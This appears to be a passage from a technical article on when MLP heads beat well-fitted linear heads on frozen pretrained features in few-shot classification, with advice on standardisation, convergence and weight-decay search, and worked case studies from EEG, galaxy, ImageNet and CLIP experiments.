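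Label noise can be especially harmful when the number of examples is close to the number of adjustable weights. The model can then only just fit the training labels, and it may need very large weights to do so, which magnify any noise. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the resulting pattern, called double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the point where a perfect fit becomes possible, and then falls again. For a least-squares linear head on 768 features, the peak would be near 768 examples, although enough weight decay removes it. With 768 examples, an MLP head with hundreds of thousands of weights is well past its own peak, so it could beat a badly regularised linear head without having learned anything nonlinear.

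Fitting wrong labels can do far more damage when there are many of them. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, which had many wrong labels, tuning the weight decay raised a linear head's test accuracy by more than 35 points. A classifier with 100% training accuracy may therefore have memorised labels harmlessly or overfitted severely. If stronger weight decay lowers training accuracy but raises validation accuracy, the perfect fit was reducing accuracy on new data.

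### Where the theory stops applying

The theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues describes infinitely wide networks, but real heads often have a few hundred hidden units. Misiakiewicz and Montanari analysed networks of finite width with a fixed random hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. The number of units and the number of examples then play symmetric roles, and the smaller of the two limits what the network can learn. A network with 256 units is limited by the examples when there are 32 of them, and by the units when there are 5,000 examples. Once there are many more units than examples, adding units neither helps nor hurts.

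A more serious limitation is the assumption that the weights stay near their initial values. Under cross-entropy loss, the weights of a head that separates its training data keep growing as long as training continues, so they eventually move far from those values. In the setting Frei and colleagues studied, they do so in a single training step. The hidden units can then turn towards the directions that matter for the task, which a kernel method cannot do because its measure of similarity is fixed in advance.

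This can greatly change how many examples are needed. Suppose the target is the output of a single nonlinear unit. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a network with one such unit can learn this target from a constant times d log d examples. With the kernel methods in their theorem, some error remains even if the number of examples grows as d², d³ or any other fixed power of d. Chizat and Bach reach a similar conclusion about margins. If the classes depend on only a few directions, adding irrelevant dimensions needn't shrink the margin of a fully trained wide network, but this isn't guaranteed when only the output layer is trained.

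Ghorbani and colleagues tested this in their second paper on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. On the original pictures, a trained network with one hidden layer and the corresponding kernel methods had similar accuracy, and all beat a linear fit. They then added noise to the fine detail of the pictures, which spread the variance more evenly over all directions. Accuracy fell for every method, but much faster for the kernel methods than for the trained network.

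An MLP head can therefore do better than kernel theory predicts, but it still needs data to find the right directions. For 768 features, d log d is about 5,100 examples before multiplying by the unknown constant, and the worked example has only 32. With so few examples, a hidden layer is likely to find a nonlinear pattern only if pretraining has already made the relevant directions prominent, as in the exclusive-or task with a 20% share.

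## Fitting the linear classifier well enough to serve as a baseline

An MLP head can beat a linear head only because the experimenter fitted the linear head badly. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) shows how much this can matter. They trained linear heads to detect epileptic seizures from the frozen features of BIOT, a network pretrained on recordings of brain activity (EEG). They measured AUC, the probability that a head scores a random seizure recording above a random recording without one, so 0.5 is chance.

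On one split of the data, a linear head trained by gradient descent for ten epochs had an AUC of 0.55, as if the features contained almost no information about seizures. Standardising the features and changing nothing else raised the AUC to 0.79, and logistic regression with a tuned penalty reached 0.84. An MLP head with an AUC of 0.80 would have scored 0.25 higher than the first linear head but 0.04 lower than the tuned logistic regression.

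Fitting a linear head well isn't difficult, because the problem is convex. The steps below apply to any frozen features. With networks like CLIP, using the class names as extra data can give an even stronger linear baseline.

### Standardise the features

Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should be computed from the training set alone, then used to rescale the validation and test examples as well.

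Training can be very slow if the features are not scaled to similar variances. If one feature has 100 times the standard deviation of another, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate small enough for the large feature. The weight on the small feature then converges about 10,000 times more slowly, because the speed depends on the variance. The Adam optimiser and its variant AdamW avoid this problem by adjusting the step for each weight. But they move all weights at roughly the same speed whatever the scale of the features, so a linear classifier on small features takes longer to produce useful scores.

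This can produce some very strange results. Johny and Sankoorikal also extracted features from an untrained copy of BIOT with random weights, and these varied 3.5 to 11 times as much as the pretrained features. After the short training run, the random features had an AUC of 0.90, 35 points above the pretrained ones. Logistic regression reduced the difference to 5 points. (The test set for this split had only two patients. Over five other splits, the random features' advantage averaged about 2 points even with the short run.)

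Scale also affects weight decay, because a feature with a tenth of the spread incurs 100 times the penalty for the same effect. This can help, since the directions with the most variance are sometimes the ones that matter, and standardising slightly lowered the AUC of the random features. In *Position*, a paper on features from heart recordings, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) therefore used the validation set to decide whether to standardise.

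Computing the averages over all the data, including the test set, leaks information into training. The harm is usually small because no labels leak, but it can hide a real difference between the training data and new data, such as images from a different hospital's scanner. The problem then appears only in use, when the head has to score new examples one at a time. In a very small training set, a feature may be zero in all of, say, 32 images but vary in new ones. Its standard deviation is then zero and the division fails, so it is safest to drop the feature.

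### Use a method that converges

For a linear head with weights w, logistic regression minimises

(1/n) × (sum of the losses on the n training examples) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

A standard solver is L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of this function from recent gradients and takes longer steps where the function is flat. It stops when the gradient is close to zero, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a learning rate or number of epochs. With stored features and a few hundred examples, it usually finishes within seconds.

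Ridge regression needs no iterations at all. Let each row of X be a training example's features, with their averages subtracted. Let Y have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, with column averages also subtracted. The weights are then

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y,

and adding the column averages back to the scores supplies the constants. The matrix to invert has one row per example, so 32 examples need only a 32 × 32 matrix, even with 768 features. (The λ here is n times larger than in the logistic formula if the squared errors are summed rather than averaged.) The disadvantage of ridge regression is that it penalises a score of 3 where the target is 1, although the head is right and confident. Its scores aren't probabilities either.

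People who prefer gradient training, perhaps to use the same code for both heads, need to search over learning rates. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) trains linear heads at 16 rates in parallel, from 0.00001 to 0.5 before adjusting for batch size, for 100 epochs each. It takes these rates from DINOv2, a widely used image network. If someone tries only one rate and it is too low, the head stays close to its random starting point. One symptom is training accuracy below 100% when there are fewer examples than features and little weight decay, since a perfect fit almost always exists in that case.

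### Search over weight decay

The scikit-learn library sets the penalty through a constant C, where λ = 1/(Cn) in the logistic formula above. A small C means strong weight decay, and the same C gives a smaller λ on a larger training set.

The best penalty can differ from the default by orders of magnitude, so the search should cover a wide range in coarse steps. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) tries nine values of C from 0.00001 to 1,000 and picks the one with the lowest validation loss, or the stronger penalty if two values tie. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tries only four, from 0.01 to 10, and chooses by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the training set and validates on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth.

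Skipping the search can make the classifier much worse, as Wang and Zhang's experiment with wrong labels showed. A penalty that is too weak tends to produce a large generalisation gap, and one that is too strong lowers both training and validation accuracy. If the best penalty found is at the edge of the range searched, a better one may lie outside it. In one of Johny and Sankoorikal's analyses, 45 of 120 selected heads were at an edge, 39 of them at the strongest penalty tried.

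Both sides of a comparison need the same hyperparameter search. Johny and Sankoorikal tested whether extra pretraining on unlabelled EEG improves a network's features. With a short training run, two versions of it raised AUC by about 21 points on a second dataset. Most of that apparent improvement came from comparing two badly trained classifiers. After an equal search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 epochs each, the gains were 2.4 and 3.1 points, and the confidence intervals included zero.

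### Check that training has finished

A solver can also stop because it has reached its iteration limit. Scikit-learn's default limit for logistic regression is 100 iterations, and the warning shown when a solver reaches it is easy to ignore. The limit was 2,000 iterations in the chest X-ray study, 5,000 in the fMRI study and 20,000 in the EEG study.

Johny and Sankoorikal counted a logistic regression as converged if it stopped before the limit without a warning and no entry of the gradient exceeded 0.00001. They used the gradient of the average loss because the gradient of the summed loss is n times larger and could fail the same test at the same solution. All 840 fits passed. They then refitted the 120 selected heads with a tolerance 1,000 times tighter, and validation AUC changed by less than 0.1 points each time. Repeating this second check only requires changing one setting and refitting.

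If the best validation score in gradient training comes at the last epoch, the head was probably still improving. The last epoch scored best in 58 of 90 fits in one set of Johny and Sankoorikal's short runs on pretrained BIOT features. The remedy is to train until the best epoch comes well before the end.

### Deal with rare classes

If only 1% of examples are positive, a head can get 99% accuracy by never predicting the positive class. Measuring recall, the share of a class's members that the head finds, exposes this failure because recall is zero for the positive class. The usual remedy is to give examples of the rare class more weight in the loss, as the chest X-ray study does. Another is to lower the score threshold for predicting the rare class, with the new threshold chosen on the validation set.

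Class weights may do little when the training set is small, because the data are then often linearly separable. Soudry and colleagues showed that on separable data, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent without weight decay approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which doesn't depend on how the examples are weighted. Class weights therefore matter only if the weight decay is strong enough or training stops early.

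AUC is useful here because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can be high even when most of the head's positive predictions are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a head detects 80 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy patients. Those 495 false alarms reduce its precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, to only 14%. Its AUC is still 0.96 if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. Berger and colleagues recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, with confidence intervals, and leaving out labels with too few test examples. In the standard test set of PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, 13 labels have fewer than ten examples.

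AUC should also be computed from raw scores rather than probabilities. The probabilities for large scores can all round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For one MLP head in the EEG study, this rounding reduced the AUC from 0.96 to 0.50.

### A clearly specified protocol

Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) asked in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* whether networks pretrained on satellite images classify such images better than networks pretrained on ordinary ones. Their linear protocol is short enough to copy. They standardise each feature on the training split, fit logistic regression with L-BFGS at C = 1, and average the results over six splits. Each split trains on 10% of a dataset, or 210 to 3,150 images depending on the dataset.

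Its main weakness is that C is fixed. With C = 1, λ is 15 times larger for 210 images than for 3,150, and neither value necessarily suits all 14 networks in the study. Searching over C might change some of the smaller differences between networks.

The linear heads still did very well. UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, has 21 classes, so the training set had ten images per class. With features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the linear head reached 95.2% test accuracy.

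A linear classifier on the version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images reached only 72.7% accuracy using the network's single summary vector. When Agrawal and colleagues instead averaged the vectors for the individual patches of the image, accuracy rose to 84.9%. A weak linear result can therefore come from the choice of features, even when the classifier is fitted well.

A more flexible head, which learns how much attention to give each patch, changed accuracy by less than one point on average for every network except the satellite version of DINOv3, where it raised accuracy by 6.0 points. This is good evidence that extra flexibility often adds little to a well-fitted linear head, although the head tested was not an MLP.

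*SwordBench* (2026) reached a similar result with other nonlinear classifiers on photographs of faces and skin lesions. The nonlinear classifiers won slightly more often than logistic regression and linear support vector machines, but the differences were not statistically significant. A small advantage could still have gone undetected.

### The Euclid galaxy study

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, seem to have found the opposite. They used 384 frozen DINOv2 features to classify galaxies photographed by the Euclid space telescope. They compared a linear head with an MLP head of 128 hidden units on four two-class tasks, with three random draws of the training labels for each task. Both heads had the same labels and test set in every run. With 1% of the available labels, the MLP head did better in all twelve comparisons.

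The measure was macro-F1. F1 for a single class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Training labels | Macro-F1, MLP head | MLP minus linear | Macro-F1, always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or featured | 612 | 0.831 | 0.036 to 0.098 | 0.406 |
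| Spiral or not | 324 | 0.484 | 0.071 to 0.147 | 0.492 |
| Edge-on or not | 698 | 0.802 | 0.131 to 0.163 | 0.461 |
| Round or cigar-shaped | 337 | 0.861 | 0.196 to 0.226 | 0.460 |

These are large differences for so few labels, but the linear head may simply have been undertrained. This is an inference from the published settings, not something that Xie and colleagues report. They trained both heads for 25 epochs with a batch size of 4,096, the number of examples that go into each update of the weights. Since 4,096 is more than the whole training set, each epoch was a single update, and each head had 25 updates in total. When a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and a similar size, AdamW moves the weight by about the learning rate at each update. At their rate of 0.001, a weight could move by only about

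25 × 0.001 = 0.025.

If the heads were initialized with PyTorch's defaults, the linear head's weights started as random numbers between −0.051 and 0.051, with a typical size of about 0.03. The random part of the head would then still have been as large as the learned part at the end of training.

Small changes to 384 weights can add up to a useful linear classifier in 25 updates, but the same updates change an MLP head's score more. Changing the weights into a hidden unit affects the score through that unit's output weight, which has an average size of 0.044 under the same defaults. The activation in this study, a smooth version of ReLU, passes on about half of a small change on average. With 128 units, the score therefore moves about 128 × 0.044 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as far as the linear head's, not counting any changes to the output weights. Under identical settings, the MLP head was probably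 trained substantially further than the linear head.

Unstandardised features may have made the fit worse. Xie and colleagues describe standardising the features for a separate set of regression tasks, where they also used ridge regression and searched over 13 penalties, but they don't mention standardising them for classification. If the features were left raw, the classifier would have learned little in 25 small steps from any feature whose values vary only slightly.

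On the spiral task, the linear head did about as well as flipping a coin for each galaxy. The differences in the table imply that its macro-F1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.41, and coin flips would score about 0.36. The MLP head did better but was still too inaccurate to be useful. It found 27% of the non-spiral galaxies, and only about 5% of the galaxies it labelled non-spiral really were. Non-spirals make up 3% of this dataset, so there were about ten in the training set and two or three in the validation set used to choose the best epoch. Even with all the labels, the MLP head's macro-F1 was only 0.496.

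Xie and colleagues say that the spiral result doesn't demonstrate useful classification, and that the twelve wins don't show that MLP heads are better in general, with other amounts of labelled data or when the network itself is fine-tuned. They also note that their labels are confident predictions by another model trained on volunteers' answers, not new human judgements. They left out galaxies without a confident label, so the tasks are easier than classifying every galaxy.

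The hidden layer may still have found a real nonlinear pattern, and larger training sets could help distinguish this from undertraining. With 5% of the labels, every training set still fits in one batch, so there are again only 25 updates, compared with 200 to 450 with all the labels. If undertraining caused the gap, the gap should persist at 5% and shrink at 100%, whereas a nonlinear pattern should usually become easier to learn as labels are added. A shrinking gap would not be conclusive, though, because the MLP head scores 0.90 to 0.95 on the three successful tasks with all the labels, which leaves less room for a difference.

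Training accuracy would be a quicker check. The spiral and round-or-cigar tasks had 324 and 337 training labels, fewer than the linear head's 385 parameters, so a fully trained head with such weak weight decay should fit them all. Training accuracy clearly below 100% would confirm that the head was not fully trained.

The best test is to refit the linear head. The *AI-ready Euclid VIS Galaxy Cutout Dataset* from China's National Astronomical Data Center (NADC) includes the feature vectors and labels for all 365,513 galaxy images. Anyone can therefore standardise the features, run logistic regression to convergence on the same few hundred galaxies, and see how much of the MLP head's advantage remains.

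## How many examples a hidden layer needs before it helps

In image studies, a flexible head often catches up with a linear one at roughly 4 to 25 shots, though in some comparisons it leads from the start and in others it still trails at 25. The crossover depends on the pretrained features and on how well the experimenter regularizes the flexible head. It can also shift if the setup favours one head. In the Euclid study, the MLP head led with only a few hundred labels, but the linear head was probably undertrained.

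### A trained attention head on ImageNet

An older comparison, *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Bär, Houlsby and colleagues, 2024), shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a more flexible head. It used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a large frozen vision transformer pretrained on nearly three billion labelled images. The transformer divides an image into 196 patches and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. An attention-pooling layer then combines these vectors into one, using learned weights that determine how much each patch contributes.

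The flexible head was a new attention-pooling layer followed by a linear classifier, both trained from scratch on the few labelled images. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Head | 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots | 25 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.5 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Trained attention pooling | 57.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| The same, with weight decay | 62.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 83.2 |
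| The same, with weight decay and feature augmentation | 63.7 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 83.6 |

Without weight decay, the flexible head was 8.6 points behind the linear head at one shot and overtook it only between 10 and 25 shots. With 1,000 classes, even one shot means 1,000 training images.

However, the two heads had different inputs. The linear head received vectors already pooled by the network's own attention layer, which had been trained on the three billion pretraining images. The flexible head had to learn pooling again from as few as 1,000 images, and a standard attention layer of this width has about four million weights (4 × 1,024²). The 8.6 points therefore include the effect of discarding a pretrained layer. An MLP head on the pooled vectors would have been a better test of whether extra flexibility helps.

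Bär and colleagues also trained the two heads differently, fitting the linear one by ridge regression and the flexible one by gradient descent, for which they tried 100 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps. They tuned both on a validation set of 12,811 images, which someone with one label per class would not have.

Comparing the flexible head with and without weight decay is more informative. Weight decay alone reduced its one-shot deficit against the linear head from 8.6 points to 4.5 and let it overtake the linear head at about five shots, though by only 0.3 points.

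### Augmenting the stored features

Feature augmentation randomly changes the stored features during training, so the head rarely trains on the same numbers twice. Bär and colleagues adapted 18 kinds of change from image processing, and the best was a version of the brightness change. For each of the 1,024 features, it finds the lowest and highest values across the image's patches and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds one random amount to that feature in every patch and reverses the rescaling. This preserves the differences between patches but shifts each feature's overall level, which presumably makes it harder for the head to memorise an image by those levels.

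Without weight decay, the brightness change raised accuracy by 6.1 points at one shot, 1.6 at five shots and only 0.3 at 25 shots. Adding weight decay made almost no further difference at one shot, where accuracy was 63.9% without it and 63.7% with it, so the two restraints seem largely interchangeable here. Coarsely rounding the features after the brightness change increased the one-shot gain to 7.7 points, but the resulting accuracy of 65.6% was still below the linear head's 66.5%.

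Rotating, shearing or shifting the grid of patches lowered accuracy at every shot count. Mixup, which blends two examples and their labels, lowered it by 1.4 points at one shot. Changing every number independently was also significantly worse in early experiments.

### The crossover moves with the network and the task

The same flexible head, with weight decay but no augmentation, behaved differently on other networks. On the smallest transformer, it overtook the linear head between 5 and 10 shots. On the largest one, when pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k instead, it trailed the linear head by 16 points at one shot and still by half a point at 25. ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained pooling layer had already learned to pool features for the test classes, and it would be hard for a new layer to improve on that.

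On seven smaller datasets, the flexible head with weight decay beat the linear head on average at every shot count, by 1.9 points at one shot and 5.5 at 25. Much of this lead came from SVHN, a set of house-number digits photographed from the street. At 25 shots, the flexible head classified 47.4% of these digits correctly and the linear head 21.5%. Without SVHN, the average lead was 0.4 points at one shot and 2.1 at 25.

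The difference in inputs probably also explains the SVHN result. A pooling layer trained mostly to recognise objects may discard the details that distinguish a 3 from an 8, while the patch vectors still contain them. Pretrained pooling can therefore help the linear head when the new task resembles pretraining and hurt it when the task is very different.

### Learning from more combinations

More varied examples can also change which head is better. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, gave the same frozen features to linear heads and to MLP heads with two hidden layers of 512 units. The heads had to predict both the shape and the colour of abstract figures, which came in 14 shapes and 14 colours. They were trained on some of the 196 combinations and tested on the rest.

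| Frozen network | Head | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | Linear | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | MLP | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | Linear | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| | MLP | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Large transformer, trained with DINO | Linear | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
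| | MLP | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Large transformer, trained with CLIP | Linear | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| | MLP | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

With features from the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the MLP starts four points behind the linear classifier, draws level at 75% and finishes three points ahead. The MLP leads at every level with features from CLIP and from a ResNet-50 trained by DINO, a method that needs no labels. In both cases, its lead is larger at 93% than at 25%.

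A small example shows how a linear head can do well on combinations it was never trained on. Suppose the features are additive, so that the vector for a red circle is a "red" vector plus a "circle" vector. Then

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

A linear head's scores satisfy the same equation. If it scores the red circle 1 and both squares −1, it must score the blue circle −1 + 1 − (−1) = 1, which is correct even though no blue circle was in the training set. An MLP head can fit the same three examples and give the blue circle any score.

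Uselis and colleagues proved a general version. If features are perfectly additive and the vectors for the different shapes and colours are sufficiently independent, two combinations per shape and per colour are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. They found that real pretrained features are only partly additive. An MLP could therefore do better, particularly once it has enough combinations to learn from.

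These results can't be converted into a number of shots, because the percentages measure variety rather than examples per class. Uselis and colleagues also used the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test combinations, to give every model its best chance. This could favour whichever head's accuracy fluctuates more during training, so the smallest differences in the table may mean little, but it is much less likely to explain the 12-point gap with DINO features.

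### CLIP-Adapter

A network like CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It converts each class name into a text vector, using a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Few-shot methods can use this classifier as a very good starting point.

CLIP-Adapter does so with a small MLP between the image vector and the text vectors. If v is an image vector of D numbers, the MLP computes

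h(v) = g(W₂ g(W₁v)),

where g is the ReLU. W₁ reduces the D numbers to D/B, which is the bottleneck, and W₂ expands them back to D. A residual link then mixes the result with the original vector:

αv + (1 − α)h(v).

The score for each class is the dot product of this mixture with the class's text vector, divided by a constant. At α = 1 the classifier is plain CLIP, and at α = 0 it relies entirely on the MLP. The bottleneck limits the number of weights. For example, D = 1,024 and B = 4 give 256 hidden units and 524,288 weights.

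*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (Fahes, Vu and colleagues, 2024) compares many such methods on 11 image datasets. With one shot, CLIP-Adapter averages 60.3% and an ordinary linear head 36.1%. CLIP-Adapter also had the class names, while the linear head had to learn every class from a single picture. Plain CLIP gets 58.9% with no labelled images, so the gap is not good evidence for the hidden layer. LP++, a linear head that also uses the text vectors, averages 63.4% at one shot and stays ahead of CLIP-Adapter up to 16 shots.

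When Fahes and colleagues removed the residual link from CLIP-Adapter by setting α to 0, one-shot accuracy fell to between 18% and 42%, depending on the learning rate, which is far worse than with no training at all.

### A linear adapter with a penalty

Fahes and colleagues also replaced the MLP with a single D × D matrix, W. The score for class k becomes vᵀWtₖ, again divided by a constant, where tₖ is the text vector. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged, so the classifier starts out as plain CLIP. Training adds the penalty

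λ‖W − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖W − I‖² is the sum of the squared changes to its entries. They set λ to 1/N for N shots. For D = 1,024 the matrix has about a million weights, twice as many as the MLP in the example above, so any advantage doesn't come from being smaller.

They trained CLIP-Adapter 13,200 times, covering 11 datasets, ten random draws of the labelled images, five shot counts, four learning rates and six values of α. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets, draws and shot counts:

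| Adapter | Worst learning rate | Average of the four | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Adapter, α = 0.3 | 47.6 | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| CLIP-Adapter, α = 0.9 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Regularised linear adapter | 68.2 | 68.4 | 68.4 |

The linear adapter is better on average because it works at any of these learning rates. CLIP-Adapter's best setting is slightly better than the linear adapter's, but that setting is hard to find with few labels. When other researchers tuned CLIP-Adapter on validation sets as small as the training sets, it averaged only 65.8% over the same shot counts, though their implementation may have differed in other ways.

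This comparison can't show that the hidden layer was the problem, because only the linear adapter had a penalty. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the penalty explains much of the linear adapter's advantage. ProLIP, the paper's main method, retrains the last linear layer of CLIP's image network, starting from its pretrained weights. With the 1/N penalty, one-shot accuracy was about 64% at every learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01. Without it, accuracy fell from 62.8% at the lowest rate to 20.0% at the highest, so a linear layer without a penalty can fail as badly as an MLP. Separating the effect of the hidden layer from that of the penalty would require testing CLIP-Adapter with a comparable penalty.

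### Class names as training examples

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, ask how many labelled images a class name is worth. Suppose the image vectors of a class are scattered around an unknown centre with variance σ² in each direction, and the text vector is a separate noisy estimate of the same centre, with variance τ². The average of n images has variance σ²/n. The best estimate of the centre weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives

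(n × image average + κ × text vector)/(n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The class name counts as much as κ extra images. In tests of this formula, the best κ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core-L, a newer and stronger network of the same kind. With κ = 8, the name has 89% of the weight with one labelled image per class and 33% with 16.

Their classifier, TASP, is a logistic regression that uses the names in two ways. Each text vector is an additional training example with an adjustable weight, and the penalty pulls the head's weights towards the zero-shot classifier rather than zero, with strength proportional to 1/n. The problem is convex, and L-BFGS solves it in about a tenth of a second for a typical dataset once the features are stored.

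Bensaid and colleagues then gave the same PE-Core-L features to several earlier methods, including CLAP, another penalised linear head, and Tip-Adapter, which compares new images with stored training images. No earlier method beat TASP at any shot count, and the closest was about a tenth of a point behind at eight shots. A version that used the names only in the penalty was practically as good as the full one, so the text needs enough weight, but the exact mechanism matters little.

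This finding has limits. On the original CLIP's weaker features, retraining parts of the network with a method called CLIP-LoRA beat TASP by 0.7 to 2.0 points. On PE-Core-L, CLIP-LoRA was 1.2 points better at one shot and no better at 16. It took about 50 minutes per dataset, compared with seconds for TASP.

The study also contains an unusually clean test of a hidden layer. An MLP head received the same features as the linear head, and both used the class names as extra training examples. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets, in per cent:

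| Head on PE-Core-L features | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, names as examples | 85.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| MLP, names as examples | 85.2 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Linear, names as examples and in the penalty (TASP) | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 91.4 |

The MLP is 0.7 points behind at one shot, level at four and 0.4 ahead at 16. The steady trend is more convincing than any single difference, because some of the differences are no larger than the variation between random draws of the training images. TASP beats the MLP at every shot count, although its lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.2. At 16 shots, using the class names better helped slightly more than adding a hidden layer. An MLP that also started from the zero-shot classifier might do even better.

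Bensaid and colleagues chose one configuration of each head for all datasets and shot counts. This treats both heads equally, but it may handicap the MLP at one shot, where it probably needs stronger regularization than at 16 shots.

The amount of data in four shots also depends on the number of classes. It is 40 images for EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite photographs, and 4,000 for ImageNet. All classes share the hidden layer, so every example helps to train it. A crossover at four shots on datasets with many classes is therefore little reason to expect one at four shots in a two-class task, which has only eight examples. The sample-size theory described earlier also depends on the total number of examples and the effective dimension, not on the number of shots.

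### Starting the hidden layer with no effect

A small MLP can help even at one shot. In *Selective, Regularized, and Calibrated*, the object-outlining study described earlier, it helped about as much at one shot as at five. But one shot provides more training data in that task than in classification, because a labelled outline gives the correct answer for every pixel.

When a system already works without the MLP, the MLP can begin as a correction of exactly zero. For a classifier, the scores would be

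Wz + b + W₂ g(W₁z + b₁),

where W and b come from a fully fitted linear head. W₂ starts at zero and W₁ starts at random values. Before training, the predictions are then identical to the linear head's. An ordinary MLP head starts with random predictions and has to relearn whatever the linear head already knew.

Only W₂ should start at zero. Its gradient depends on the outputs of the hidden units, which are not zero because W₁ is random, so W₂ can change at the first step. The gradient for W₁ passes through W₂ and is therefore zero at first, but W₁ starts to change once W₂ has changed. If W₁, b₁ and W₂ all started at zero, every ReLU unit would output zero and neither matrix would ever change. CLIP-Adapter would have a similar problem even if only W₂ started at zero, because its output passes through a second ReLU, and the usual software sets the gradient of a ReLU at zero to zero. Removing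 the second ReLU solves this problem.

With this design, early stopping can return the initial state, which is the linear head, if training never improves validation accuracy. Weight decay on the hidden layer also pulls the classifier back towards the linear head, whereas in an ordinary MLP head it pulls the scores towards zero. This requires either keeping W and b fixed or penalising their distance from the fitted values.

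A correction that starts at zero still needs weight decay, a low learning rate or early stopping to keep accuracy from falling during training. ProLIP also starts from plain CLIP, with 58.9% accuracy, but without a penalty its accuracy fell to 20.0% when trained on one example per class at the highest learning rate.

### Practical settings

None of these studies varied the width of the hidden layer on its own. Uselis and colleagues used up to two layers of 512 units and found diminishing returns from more complex heads. In theory, extra units also matter little when examples are few, so a single layer of 128 to 512 units is a reasonable default. It is better to tune the learning rate and weight decay than the width. In the CLIP-Adapter runs with α = 0.3, varying the learning rate alone changed average accuracy by more than 20 points.

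The best weight decay depends on the number of shots. Fahes and colleagues tested several fixed penalties on ProLIP with a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Penalty λ | Accuracy at 1 shot (%) | Accuracy at 16 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 71.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 75.3 |
| 0.01 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| 0 | 50.6 | 73.3 |

A strong penalty is nearly ideal at one shot but lowers the score by more than four points at 16 shots. When there are too few labels to tune the penalty weight λ, making it proportional to 1/N is a sensible rule, and both ProLIP and TASP use it. Keeping C fixed in scikit-learn has the same effect. These experiments penalised linear layers, so an MLP head may need a different constant, but the reason for relaxing the penalty as the number of labels grows is the same.

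If the head has a residual link, the weight on the original features, α, should usually be higher when there are fewer shots. At CLIP-Adapter's lowest learning rate, the best α was 0.5 at one shot and 0.3 at 16. Too large an α can prevent almost all learning. At the same learning rate with α = 0.9, accuracy rose only from 60.7% at one shot to 61.1% at 16.

The simplest way to augment the data is to crop and flip each training image at random, run about ten versions through the frozen network and store all the features. In Bensaid and colleagues' study, this raised the linear head's accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Fahes and colleagues found that ten versions did nearly as well as 300 with CLIP, but extra versions didn't help at all with SigLIP. Changing the features directly, as Bär and colleagues did, takes less compute because the images pass through the network only once. It helped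 their flexible head far more, but that head worked on patch vectors. An MLP head on a single pooled vector has no patches from which to compute a feature's range, so the range would have to come from the whole training set, and the head may not get the same benefit.

All these restraints are meant to improve accuracy on new images. They may or may not also make an MLP head a more trustworthy probe, depending on how easily the head can still memorise random labels.

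## Choosing between the two with few labels to validate on

In the cleanest of the image comparisons, the linear and MLP heads were less than a point apart at every shot count from 1 to 16. A small validation set can't measure a difference that small. If a head's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n new examples has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

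For a true accuracy of p = 0.8 and n = 20 validation examples, the standard error is 0.089, or about 9 points. A head that is right 80% of the time will therefore often score 70% or 90%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 validation examples.

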